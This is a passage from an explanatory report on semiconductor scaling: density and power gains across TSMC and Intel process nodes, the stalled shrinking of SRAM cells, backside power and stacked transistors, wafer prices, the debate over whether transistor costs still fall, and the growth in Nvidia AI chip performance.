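| N2 | N3E | up to 1.2 | 1.15 | 0.021 µm² | late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | – | 1.07–1.10 | – | late 2026 or 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.23 | 1.2 | below 0.017 µm² | 2028 (planned) |
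| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | – | – | 0.021 µm² | 2025 |

N3E is the second version of N3. N2P is a slightly faster version of N2 with the same design rules, so its density is the same.

TSMC (2025) announced that A14 would have more than 20 percent higher logic density than N2. Its product page, *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, repeats that figure, which Tom's Hardware gives more exactly as 1.23 times. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), the newest details are in a paper that TSMC plans to present on 12 December 2026, which gives a chip density gain of about 20 percent.

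TSMC (2026) has since announced two successors for 2029. A12 adds power wiring on the back of the wafer. A13 is a "direct shrink" of A14 that saves 6 percent of the area, a rare modern example of the original quadratic scaling. Shrinking every length by 3 percent would reduce the area to 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94 of what it was, which matches TSMC's figure.

The date for mass production of A16 is uncertain. The VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) put it in the last quarter of 2026, while Tom's Hardware reported a delay to 2027. Both could be right, since a process can be ready some time before a customer orders chips in quantity.

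Absolute densities are harder to establish than gains. Besides the 238 million logic transistors per square millimetre for 18A, Martins and Kobylinska quote TechInsights estimates of 313 million for N2 and 231 million for Samsung's competing process. The N2 estimate is 2.3 times the 137.6 million that Angstronomics measured for N5, but TSMC's stated logic gains over the same two steps multiply to only about 1.9. The estimates probably assume different mixes of cells.

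### Speed and power

TSMC states speed and power as alternatives. A customer moving a design to N2 can run it up to 15 percent faster at the same power, or keep the speed and save up to 30 percent of the power. Multiplying the power that remains by the gain in chip density shows what happens to the heat per unit area if the speed stays the same:

| Step | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Power density at the same speed |
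|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 0.81–0.86 |
| N2P to A16 | +8–10% | −15–20% | 0.86–0.94 |
| N2 to A14 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 0.84–0.90 |

Power density falls in every row. This reverses the pattern that led to dark silicon.

The power savings are close to what Dennard's 1974 rules would give for such small shrinks. If logic becomes 1.2 times denser, lengths have shrunk by an average factor of √1.2, or 1.095. Under those rules, each circuit would use 1/1.095³ = 0.76 times as much power at the old clock speed, a saving of 24 percent. TSMC states 25 to 30 percent for N2. The comparison somewhat favors N2, because TSMC's figure assumes the extra speed has been traded for lower power and the figure from Dennard's rules does not.

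Much of the saving comes from better transistors and circuits, which need not be smaller. Intel's 18A-P is compatible with designs for 18A, yet the VLSI Symposium lists it as 9 percent faster at the same power. Part of A14's gain also comes from new cells. 快科技's *台积电1.4nm制程取得重大进展！客户可以开始设计芯片了* (2026) reports that TSMC now says A14 is 14 percent faster than N2P, with a new kind of fast cell for the parts of a chip that limit its clock. N2P is 5 percent faster than N2, so A14 would be about 20 percent faster than N2. TSMC's other statements give 15 percent, so the two comparisons presumably used different circuits.

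### The names against the gains

From 3 to 2, the name falls by a factor of 1.5. If it were a length, density would rise by 1.5², or 2.25 times, but TSMC announced 1.15 times for a whole chip. The next table takes κ from the names and works out the effective exponent, the power of κ that gives the stated gain:

| Step | κ from the names | κ² | Stated chip gain | Exponent, chip | Exponent, logic |
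|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | 1.67 | 2.78 | 1.3 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| N3E to N2 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.15 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| N2P to A16 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.07–1.10 | 0.30–0.43 | – |
| N2 to A14 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

A low exponent means that the number in the process name fell faster than the lengths on the chip. It is not evidence against the quadratic relation between length and density. A chip density gain of 1.15 corresponds to lengths that are 7 percent shorter on average, while the number in the name fell by 33 percent.

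The word "node" has also changed meaning. In the 2003 industry roadmap, a node still meant a doubling of density. In a paper listed in TSMC's *Logic*, the company's engineers write that N2 delivers "a full node benefit", with a density gain of just over 1.15x.

From N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028, chip density increases by a factor of 1.3 × 1.15 × 1.2 = 1.79, or 7.6 percent a year, which doubles it in about nine and a half years. Logic density increases by a factor of 2.36, or 11 percent a year, which doubles it in about six and a half years. Doubling every two years would give a factor of 16 over the same period.

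### The bit cell that stopped shrinking

SRAM used to shrink along with logic. Each bit cell normally has six transistors, and a processor may contain hundreds of millions of cells, so engineers make them as small as they can. TSMC's densest cell was 0.021 square micrometres at N5. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reported that the cell shrank by only 5 percent at N3, while logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times denser. At N3E, the cell was 0.021 square micrometres again.

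Logic had gained much of its density from changes to the layout of standard cells, such as removing fins and wiring tracks. The densest bit cells already used one fin per transistor, so they had none to remove. Smaller transistors also vary more from one to the next, and a cell whose transistors are badly matched can lose its bit at low voltage.

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* concluded that the historical rate of SRAM shrinking was "officially dead", although it still expected somewhat denser memory.

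TSMC's own summary of its 2025 conference paper, in *Memory*, gives N2 an SRAM cell of 0.021 square micrometres, the same as at N5, and a density of 38.1 million bits per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported a similar density, 38 million bits per square millimetre, but said the cell would shrink to about 0.0175 square micrometres.

TSMC's figure is the one to use, and there is a likely explanation for the other. Tom's Hardware listed 31.8 million bits per square millimetre for N3E. If someone assumed that the whole rise to 38 million came from a smaller cell, the cell would measure

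0.021 × 31.8/38 = 0.0176 µm²

which is almost the published figure. The assumption fails because a block of memory contains more than cells. It also needs circuits that select, read and write them, known as the periphery.

At 38.1 million bits per square millimetre, each bit takes up 0.0262 square micrometres. The cell accounts for 0.021 of that, or 80 percent. TSMC says the block is 1.1 times as dense as in the previous process. Each bit in that process therefore took up about 0.0289 square micrometres, and the cell accounted for 73 percent of it. So the periphery per bit shrank by about a third while the cell stayed the same size. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that TSMC put more cells on each bitline, the shared wire that carries data in and out of a column. With longer columns, the block needs fewer sets of reading and writing circuits.

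Shrinking the periphery further can raise memory density by less than 25 percent over N2. A block with no periphery would hold 47.6 million bits per square millimetre, 25 percent more than N2 does, but a working memory needs some periphery.

According to TechPowerUp, the dense memory cell in Intel's 18A measures 0.021 square micrometres, 0.88 times the area of the cell in its predecessor, Intel 3. Its memory blocks hold 38.1 million bits per square millimetre, the same as TSMC's. Intel had been behind on memory density and caught up while TSMC's cell stayed the same size.

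A14 should bring the first substantial reduction in TSMC's SRAM cell size since 2020. IT之家 reports a cell below 0.017 square micrometres, at least 19 percent smaller than N2's. This increases density by a factor of about 1.24, the same as for logic. 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) describes it as the end of an eight-year standstill. Over those eight years, the gain averages 2.7 percent a year.

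### Why the whole chip gains less than its logic

Suppose that the parts of a chip take up shares a₁, a₂ and so on of its area, and that a new process makes each part denser by a factor of g₁, g₂ and so on. Each part now needs its old area divided by its own gain. The chip as a whole becomes denser by

G = 1 / (a₁/g₁ + a₂/g₂ + …)

Take TSMC's mixture of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue, with gains of 1.6, 1.05 and 1.1:

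G = 1 / (0.5/1.6 + 0.3/1.05 + 0.2/1.1) = 1 / (0.313 + 0.286 + 0.182) = 1.28

When logic density rises by a factor of 1.6, the density of the whole chip rises by a factor of 1.28. If the SRAM does not shrink, as at N3E, the chip's factor is 1.26, close to the 1.3 that TSMC states for that process. An ordinary weighted average of the gains would give 1.34, which is too high because it gives too much weight to the fast-shrinking part.

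The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra cores can speed up a program. Even if logic shrank to nothing, this chip would become only 2.1 times denser, because the SRAM and analogue circuits would still take up 47 percent of the old area.

The overall density gain depends heavily on the chip's mix of circuits. With the same three gains, a chip with 70 percent logic, 20 percent SRAM and 10 percent analogue would become 1.39 times denser, while one with 30 percent logic and 60 percent SRAM would become only 1.18 times denser.

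The mix of logic, SRAM and analogue also changes as a design moves from one process to the next. After the step in the example, logic takes up 40 percent of the smaller chip, SRAM 37 percent and analogue 23 percent. Repeating the same three gains would make the chip only 1.23 times denser. Futurum's *Look Past IBM's 0.7nm Label* reports that SRAM's share of advanced chips has climbed towards 30 percent and beyond. TSMC's chip figures use the same mix every time, so multiplying them slightly overstates the gain for a design that keeps the same functions. From N5 to A14, such a design would become about 1.7 times denser instead of 1.8.

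The formula can also test whether a company's figures are consistent. For N2, a logic gain of 1.2 and an SRAM gain of 1.1 produce the stated chip gain of 1.15 if analogue circuits gain 1.11. For A14, gains of 1.23 in logic and 1.24 in SRAM produce the stated 1.2 if analogue circuits gain 1.09. Both analogue gains are plausible. If A14 had kept N2's bit cell instead of using a new one, its chip gain would have been about 1.12 rather than 1.2.

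### A gate on every side

N2 and 18A both replaced the FinFET with a gate-all-around transistor, whose gate surrounds the channel completely. In a FinFET, the gate covers the top and two sides of an upright fin, but the bottom of the fin joins the silicon below, where the gate has less control. TechSpot explains that the channel in the new design consists of thin, horizontal, stacked sheets, all enclosed by the gate. Intel calls its version RibbonFET.

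Better gate control lets the transistor switch off more sharply. In an experimental IBM nanosheet transistor listed by the VLSI Symposium, leakage falls tenfold for each drop of about 70 millivolts in gate voltage, compared with about 78 for a typical older transistor and 60 for a perfect gate. A threshold voltage of 0.30 volts could then fall to 0.27 without increasing leakage. If the supply voltage also fell by 0.03 volts, from 0.75 to 0.72, switching energy would drop by about 8 percent. FinFETs had already provided some of this saving, and the 60-millivolt limit leaves little more to gain.

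Sheets also provide more channel width in the same space. For example, a sheet 30 nanometres wide and 5 thick measures 70 nanometres around, so a stack of three gives 210 nanometres of channel width above a strip of silicon 30 nanometres wide, not counting the gaps on either side. A designer who needs less current can use narrower sheets, whereas with fins the only option is to remove whole fins. Cells can therefore be shorter without finer printing.

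### Power from the back of the wafer

Until recently, power wires and signal wires shared the layers above the transistors. Power wires have to be thick to limit voltage loss, so they take up room that signal wires could use.

With backside power, the manufacturer builds the transistors and the signal wiring, turns the wafer over, thins it and adds the power wiring on the other side. Intel introduced this method in 18A. TSMC's A16 connects the power wires directly to the transistors from below. TSMC says this frees the front for signals and greatly reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors.

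The density gain of up to 1.10 for A16 comes largely from this rearrangement. If no length shrinks, κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the effective exponent is undefined, however much the density has risen. The table gives an exponent for A16 only because its name denotes a smaller length than N2's.

The gain from backside power depends on the chip's design. TSMC recommends A16 for high-performance chips with complicated signal wiring and dense power networks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* notes that backside power adds cost and that many other chips would benefit little, so A14 comes without it and A12 follows for chips that need it. Bit cells benefit less than logic. According to TechPowerUp, the backside connections in Intel's memory blocks serve the circuits around the array of cells.

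Moving the power wires and wrapping the gate around the channel are steps a manufacturer can take only once each. Later improvements to either will be smaller.

### One transistor on top of another

A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one kind of transistor above its opposite, which removes one of the two rows in a standard cell and the gap between them.

Stacking one transistor on another at best halves the area of a cell. In practice the saving is smaller, because the lower transistor still needs connections to the wiring and the cell must be tall enough for its signal wires. Futurum reports that IBM estimates stacking would reduce the height of an SRAM cell by more than 40 percent, using existing printing technology. If the width stays the same, a 40 percent reduction makes the memory 1/0.6 = 1.67 times denser. That is a larger gain than TSMC's bit cell will have made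 between 2020 and 2028.

Stacked transistors exist in laboratories. TSMC first demonstrated them in 2023, with a gate pitch of 48 nanometres (Gianfagna, 2025, *TSMC Describes Technology Innovation Beyond A14*). At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, Intel had a paper on working inverters with a 45-nanometre pitch and with power and contacts on the back, and Samsung had one on stacked transistors with a 42-nanometre pitch. Samsung's pitch is tighter than the 48 nanometres that Ahmad and Wagner give as the practical limit so far, but going from 48 to 42 would raise density by only 14 percent, and stacking could contribute several times as much.

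Research on new channel materials has not yet brought gates much closer together either. The research centre imec has built transistors with channels a few atoms thick, which should eventually allow shorter gates, but their tightest contact pitch was 50 nanometres, almost the same as the gate pitch of N5.

The international industry roadmap that Gargini chairs projected, in its editions of the early 2020s, that lateral dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028 and that further density gains would come from building upwards. TSMC's plans fit this reasonably well. The company says that A14 gains its density through "dimensional scaling" in 2028, but A13 shrinks by only 3 percent in 2029, which suggests that little lateral scaling may be left. The numbers in node names will still keep falling. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that imec expects stacked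 transistors to become viable at the node it calls 0.7 nm. The name of imec's 0.3 nm node cannot refer to the length of any transistor's gate, because neighbouring atoms in silicon are 0.24 nanometres apart.

### What layers add

Stacking follows a different rule from shrinking. If a chip has n layers of transistors and every length shrinks by κ, its density becomes

D′ = n · κ² · D

Density increases only in proportion to the number of layers, because stacking uses a single dimension, height. Matching the fourfold gain from halving the length and width of each transistor would therefore take four layers.

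If a manufacturer added one layer every two years, the second layer would double the chip's density, but the third would raise it by only 50 percent and the fourth by 33 percent. After ten years the chip would have six layers and six times its original density, whereas five shrinks by a factor of 1.41 each would have given 32 times. Doubling every two years through stacking alone would require 32 layers by then, and each layer of logic adds processing steps and therefore cost.

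Heat is a larger problem for stacking than for shrinking. Halving every length at a fixed voltage and clock speed doubles the heat per unit area. Stacking four layers of unchanged circuits quadruples it, minus any savings from shorter wires, and the middle layers are further from any cooling. Intel's engineers had to manage this heat in a neural-network processor with one chip bonded on top of another. According to a VLSI Symposium paper, they placed temperature sensors less than 216 micrometres apart and slowed individual cores as they warmed up, which reduced the delay on one workload by 24 percent.

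Memory makers have stacked far more layers than logic makers have. Kioxia and Sandisk bonded two flash memory arrays of 218 layers each, as a step towards more than 1,000 layers. Flash has two advantages over logic for stacking. One etching step can cut through many layers at once, and most of the cells are idle at any moment, so they produce little heat.

A vertical design can make DRAM denser even without extra layers. In 2003 the industry planned for a memory cell to take up 6F², where F is half the pitch. SK Hynix's new design stands the transistor upright and takes up only 4F², which makes the memory 1.5 times denser at the same pitch. A cell in a flat grid of lines and spaces cannot be smaller than 2F by 2F, so further gains would have to come from a smaller F or from more layers.

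The density of connections between bonded chips still rises with the inverse square of their pitch, the distance from one connection to the next, because they cover a flat surface. TSMC says that stacking two A14 chips will provide 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as stacking two N2 chips. IT之家 gives the new pitch as 4.5 micrometres. If the whole gain comes from the pitch, the older pitch must be 4.5 × √1.8 ≈ 6 micrometres. Reducing the pitch by about a quarter would then give 80 percent more connections per unit area, a larger proportional gain than A14 offers in transistor density.

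## What a transistor costs as shrinks yield less

Shrinking transistors makes them cheaper only if density rises by a larger percentage than the cost of processing a wafer. For decades, density doubled with each generation while wafers became only slightly more expensive. With TSMC's newest processes, the two increases are about the same size, and people in the industry disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper.

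### The break-even rule

Some chips on every wafer have defects. The share that works is the yield, and it affects the cost of a transistor as much as density does:

cost per working transistor = processing cost per area / (density × yield)

If a new process multiplies the processing cost by w, the density by g and the yield by y, it multiplies the cost per transistor by w/(g · y). If the yield stays the same, transistors get cheaper only if g is greater than w.

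A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Suppose an N5 wafer costs $16,000 and holds 134 million transistors per square millimetre, the average for Apple's first N5 chip. A billion transistors then cost about $1.70, or $2.10 if only 80 percent of the chips work.

Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose 5.5 percent a year between 1983 and 1998, or 17 percent over a typical three-year generation. Density doubled each generation, so the cost per transistor fell to 1.17/2 = 0.59 of what it was. Yields also improved. A rise in yield from 60 to 70 percent within one generation would have cancelled the increase in processing cost and let the cost per transistor fall by half.

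N3E did much worse. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, reported that N3E wafers cost about 35 percent more than N5 wafers. They put the densest logic at 1.56 times its N5 density, so each transistor in it costs 1.35/1.56 = 0.87 times as much as on N5. They called this the weakest improvement from any major process in more than 50 years. Across a whole chip, density rises by only 30 percent, so the average transistor costs 4 percent more. Memory cells did not shrink, so they cost 35 percent more.

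### What wafers are reported to cost

TSMC does not comment on its prices, and large customers such as Apple probably pay less than others. All the figures in this table are press reports or outside estimates:

| Process | Price of a 300 mm wafer |
|---|---|
| N7 | $9,300–10,000 |
| N5 | $13,500–17,500 |
| N3 | $18,000–20,000 in earlier reports, $25,000–27,000 in later ones |
| N2 | about $30,000 |
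| A16 | up to $45,000 |

The lowest N5 figure is an average selling price for 2020 from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer*, and the highest is the midpoint of a range Epoch AI uses to estimate chip production. The A16 price is the least certain. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* inferred that a rumoured $45,000 price was for A16, while TechNode (2025) gave the same price for the 1.4 nm process.

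In 2025 some reports had N2 wafers costing 50 percent more than N3 wafers, and others 10 to 20 percent more. Both versions appear in TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025). They mostly agree that an N2 wafer costs about $30,000 and differ over N3. The larger increase assumes about $20,000 for an N3 wafer. Omar Sohail of the technology site Wccftech gives $25,000 for N3E and $27,000 for N3P, a later version. The choice decides how N2 compares:

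| Step | Wafer price | Density | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year generation, 1983–98 (processing cost) | 1.17 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| N5 to N3E, densest logic | 1.35 | 1.56 | 0.87 |
| N5 to N3E, whole chip | 1.35 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| N3E to N2, whole chip, N3E at $25,000 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| N3E to N2, whole chip, N3E at $20,000 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| N2 to A16, whole chip, A16 at $45,000 | 1.50 | 1.07–1.10 | 1.36–1.40 |

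Comparing N5 directly with N2 avoids the disputed N3 price. At $16,000 for an N5 wafer and $30,000 for an N2 wafer, the wafer price rises by a factor of 1.88 and whole-chip density by a factor of 1.50, so a transistor costs 25 percent more. Even if an N5 wafer costs $17,500, a transistor costs 15 percent more at N2. For logic alone, TSMC's stated density gains multiply to about 1.9, so the price per transistor hardly changes.

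These prices are not adjusted for inflation, and N5 and N2 are five years apart. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* uses an inflation rate of 4 percent a year to show how hard it has become to cut costs. At that rate, prices rise 8.2 percent in two years, more than a 7 percent gain in density can offset. Over five years they rise 22 percent, which would account for most of the 25 percent increase.

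Wafer prices also include TSMC's profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 59.9 percent in 2025, according to TSMC (2026). For late 2019, shortly before N5 went on sale, TSMC had forecast 48 to 50 percent. If those margins applied to each wafer, an N5 wafer would have cost about $8,200 to make and an N2 wafer about $12,000, or 47 percent more. Density rose by almost the same percentage, so the production cost per transistor would have stayed about the same. This estimate is rough because the margins cover all of TSMC's processes and N2 had barely entered production in 2025.

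Prices then rose on processes that had not changed. 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* reported that TSMC raised some N3 prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026 and planned a further 5 to 10 percent on N2, N3 and N5 by early 2027. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported larger increases. If TSMC raises every price by the same proportion, transistors become more expensive on every process, but their relative costs stay the same.

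### Why costs fell for so long

According to Flamm, the cost of a transistor could fall 20 to 30 percent a year because the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed about the same. Each new process needed more expensive equipment, but manufacturers offset this by periodically moving to larger wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, so a machine processes that much more silicon at each step.

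The industry last moved to larger wafers around 2002, at the 130-nanometre node. It expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers at 22 nanometres but never did. According to figures Intel published in 2015, its processing cost per area rose 2.5-fold between the 130 and 14 nanometre nodes, with no move to larger wafers to bring it back down.

Manufacturers rarely publish their costs, so Flamm used prices to look for the slowdown. Export prices for Korean DRAM fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2 percent a year until 2016. But by 2011, three companies had more than 80 percent of DRAM sales, so weaker competition may also have kept prices up.

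For processors, Flamm collected the list prices that Intel published every month or two from the mid-1990s to 2014. A new processor usually differs from the old one, so simply comparing their prices would mix better quality with lower cost. For each pair of consecutive price lists, he used a regression to estimate how price depends on features such as clock speed, number of cores, memory and power. The model also estimates how much the price of a processor with fixed features changed between the two lists. He linked 162 of these changes into one index:

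| Period | Yearly fall in price for fixed features |
|---|---|
| December 2001 to April 2004 | 50% |
| April 2004 to January 2006 | 10% |
| January 2006 to January 2009 | 35% |
| January 2009 to November 2010 | 13% |
| November 2010 to July 2014 | 3.5% |

The index has several weaknesses. Flamm had no sales figures, so a processor that hardly anyone bought counts as much as a bestseller. Some comparisons before late 1999 use fewer than 15 prices. Large computer makers also paid less than the list price, and a European Commission antitrust investigation found that Intel had given heavy, undisclosed discounts before 2006.

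Byrne, Oliner and Sichel used the same list prices and found no slowdown. In their index, prices fell about 42 percent a year in both 2000–2004 and 2009–2013. They used only prices from each processor's first year, because Intel had almost stopped cutting the list prices of older models and might have been giving hidden discounts instead. They also measured quality by a single benchmark score.

Flamm blames the use of a single score, because features that make a processor more expensive to produce affect its price separately from its speed, and leaving them out can distort the result. In a simulated market where the price of a processor with the same features fell by $10, a model that used only speed estimated a fall of $75. He also cites Sawyer and So, who used only first-year prices but included more features, and found much smaller price falls in recent years.

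Flamm compared list prices with shop prices for 163 processors to test for hidden discounts. The relationship between the two did not change after 2006. But his shop prices end in 2010, just before the period where the two studies disagree most. He makes a good case against the single benchmark score, but the exact rate of price decline after 2010 remains uncertain.

Intel also began a campaign to raise its profit margins around 2010, when its rival AMD was weak. Processor prices could therefore have stopped falling even if production costs kept falling.

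### The dispute since 2012

Intel did publish cost curves, but they contradict each other. Flamm read these yearly falls in cost per transistor from charts that Intel showed investors in 2012 and 2015:

| Step | 2012 chart | 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 65 nm | 30% | 16% |
| 65 to 45 nm | 28% | 18% |
| 45 to 32 nm | 18% | 14% |
| 32 to 22 nm | 18% | 13% |
| 22 to 14 nm | – | 19% |

A transistor at 22 nanometres cost 11 percent as much as one at 90 nanometres in the 2012 chart, but 26 percent as much in the 2015 chart. The 2012 chart shows progress slowing after 2007, while the 2015 chart shows it speeding up at the end. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from the area of real chips to a theoretical area based on its design rules. He also found it odd that area per transistor fell by exactly 38 percent at each of five nodes, which suggests a trend line rather than measurements.

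Intel also forecast in its 2015 chart that a transistor would cost 41 percent less at 10 nanometres. It expected to ship that process in 2017 but shipped it in 2019, so even if the cost did fall by 41 percent, it fell by 10 percent a year instead of 21. Intel still said in September 2017 that costs were falling quickly, but Flamm knows of no such claim since.

Other companies reported the opposite. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said transistors cost more at 14 nanometres and would continue to do so. At a conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google said transistor costs had stopped falling at 28 nanometres, a process that entered mass production around 2012, and had stayed flat since. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, his chart shows flat or rising costs. Zvi Or-Bach, who had said the same in 2014, took Shah's statement as confirmation, though his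 company develops stacked chips and benefits if shrinking no longer lowers costs.

Analysts disagree about when cost per transistor stopped falling. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that it was flat or fell slightly through N3E and rises at N2 and A16. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, also concludes that wafer cost per unit area is now rising faster than transistor density.

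Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, so charts that seem to conflict could both be right. Intel's curves show what Intel spends to process silicon. A company that buys from a foundry also pays the foundry's profit and its own design costs. Flamm points out that a 2015 cost curve from GlobalFoundries probably covered only processing, while many charts that showed costs rising below 28 nanometres probably included design and masks.

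Cost estimates depend just as much on the assumed density. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that a wafer cost $9,346 at 7 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm in 2020. In its model, a large chip costs $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm, so a 5 nm wafer produces about 1.78 times as many working chips. That is close to TSMC's advertised density gain of 1.84. With the gain of 1.52 that Angstronomics measured and the same share of working chips, the 5 nm chip would cost about 20 percent more than the 7 nm one.

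PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* objects that if transistors had stopped getting cheaper, the best desktop processors would now cost thousands of dollars. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the silicon can be a small part of a processor's price. At $1.70 per billion, ten billion transistors cost $17, and the manufacturer can absorb a large increase in that cost.

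Settling the dispute would require the processing cost of a wafer and the yield for each process and year, and the area of the same design on both processes. The year matters because equipment makes up more than two-thirds of a wafer's cost, according to Hutcheson in *The Chip Insider*. An old process looks cheap once its machines are paid off. TechInsights sells estimates of this kind for 21 manufacturers in its *Market Model* (2025), but the actual costs are in the companies' private accounts.

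The public evidence supports a moderate version of the sceptics' claim. The steady fall in cost per transistor of 20 to 30 percent a year ended by about 2012. Costs probably kept falling for some manufacturers afterwards, especially Intel, and logic still became slightly cheaper at N3E. But for a whole chip, the price per transistor has risen since N5, at least before adjusting for inflation.

The effective exponent has also fallen. In the typical generation of 1983–98, transistors per dollar grew as about κ^1.5. From N5 to N3E, the exponent was about −0.3, taking κ as the average shrink that matches the whole-chip density gain. The exponent is negative because wafer prices now grow slightly faster than the square of the shrink.

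### Factories

Leading-edge factories cost $20 billion to $30 billion, and a single EUV machine costs about $200 million. Patel and Ahmad compared two process generations at TSMC's Arizona site. TSMC planned to spend $12–13 billion on capacity for 20,000 N5 wafers a month, then raised the total to $40 billion to add 30,000 N3 wafers a month. The investment per wafer of monthly capacity rose 38 to 55 percent, from $600,000–650,000 for N5 to $900,000–930,000 for N3.

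A manufacturer has to keep such a factory busy to recover its cost. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in 2018 after finding that most of its customers had no plans to use a 7 nm process. That left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel developing more advanced logic processes.

### Designing a chip

A customer also pays for the design and a set of masks before selling any chips. Flamm cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nanometres, $170 million at 28 and $270 million at 14. A set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometres and $10 million to $18 million at 14.

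Press reports give a figure of $725 million for 2 nm but disagree about what it covers. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) describes it as the cost of developing one chip. Tom's Hardware thinks it more likely covers a whole family of chips, and TechNode describes it as the cost of bringing TSMC's process into production. The last reading seems unlikely because TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025.

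These costs are fixed, so their effect depends on how many chips the customer sells. At 14 nanometres, masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer in an order of 5,000, and $20,000 to $36,000 in an order of 500, which is more than the $6,000 to $10,000 Flamm estimates for processing the wafer. Intel, which sold hundreds of millions of processors a year, could spread the cost of its masks over far more wafers than most foundry customers could. Flamm thinks this may explain why Intel reported falling costs while others complained of rising ones.

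If moving to a new process adds F to the fixed costs and saves s on each chip, the customer breaks even after selling

N = F / s

The difference in design cost between 28 and 14 nanometres is $100 million. With F at that value, a saving of $5 per chip pays off after 20 million chips, and a saving of $1 after 100 million. If the new process saves nothing per chip, no volume recovers the extra design cost, and the customer must have another reason to move, such as higher speed or lower power.

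Many companies have therefore stayed on older processes. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next one. Makers of simple chips for household devices went back to factories that use 200-millimetre wafers, and in 2016 the industry expected the capacity of those factories to grow almost 20 percent by 2020.

Designers can also split a product into chiplets, smaller chips that they connect in one package. They can then make the logic on the expensive process and the memory and analogue circuits, which hardly shrink, on a cheaper one. AMD and Intel do this in their desktop or laptop processors, although connecting the chiplets costs money and uses extra power.

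The newest factories have enough customers despite high prices. 董 reports that Apple and Nvidia have reserved nearly all of TSMC's N2 and N3 capacity. Apple can spread the fixed costs over the many phones it sells, and Nvidia's AI chips sell for so much that the price of a wafer matters less. 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) adds that some other customers cannot get extra wafers and have begun looking for another supplier, which could bring orders to Samsung.

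## 2012 to 2026: where the gains of AI chips came from

Nvidia can absorb high wafer prices partly because its AI chips have improved much faster than the transistors on them. Between 2016 and 2026, its leading chip's speed at 16-bit arithmetic rose about 190-fold, while transistor density rose about 8-fold. The difference came from more silicon per package, faster clocks and circuits built for AI. With numbers shorter than 16 bits, speed rose about 1,650-fold.

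### Arithmetic that splits up

A neural network spends most of its computation multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry of the result combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second and does not depend on any other entry. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices produces 16.8 million entries, which a chip could in principle compute all at once. Because almost all the work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law implies that doubling the number of arithmetic units nearly halves the time. By Pollack's rule, doubling the transistors in an ordinary processor core speeds it up far less.

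Matrix multiplication also reuses its data. Two matrices of size n by n contain 2n² numbers, but multiplying them takes n³ multiplications, so each number takes part in n of them. A chip can therefore fetch a number from memory once and use it thousands of times. The chip's arithmetic units all perform the same steps, so one instruction can control many of them, and less of the chip is needed to fetch and decode instructions.

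GPUs already worked this way because graphics also requires many similar calculations. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) dates the current wave of AI to AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two GPUs in 2012.

### How fast the chips improved

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 chips and boards that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. For each quantity, they fitted a straight line to its logarithm over time, which gives an average growth rate:

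| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 16-bit speed, counting sparsity | 73% | 1.27 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 16-bit speed per watt, fastest chip of each year | 55% | 1.57 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years |

Sparsity is a feature that doubles the rated speed if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) says programmers basically ignored it, because forcing half the numbers to zero made their models less accurate. The doubling time of 1.43 years is therefore more useful.

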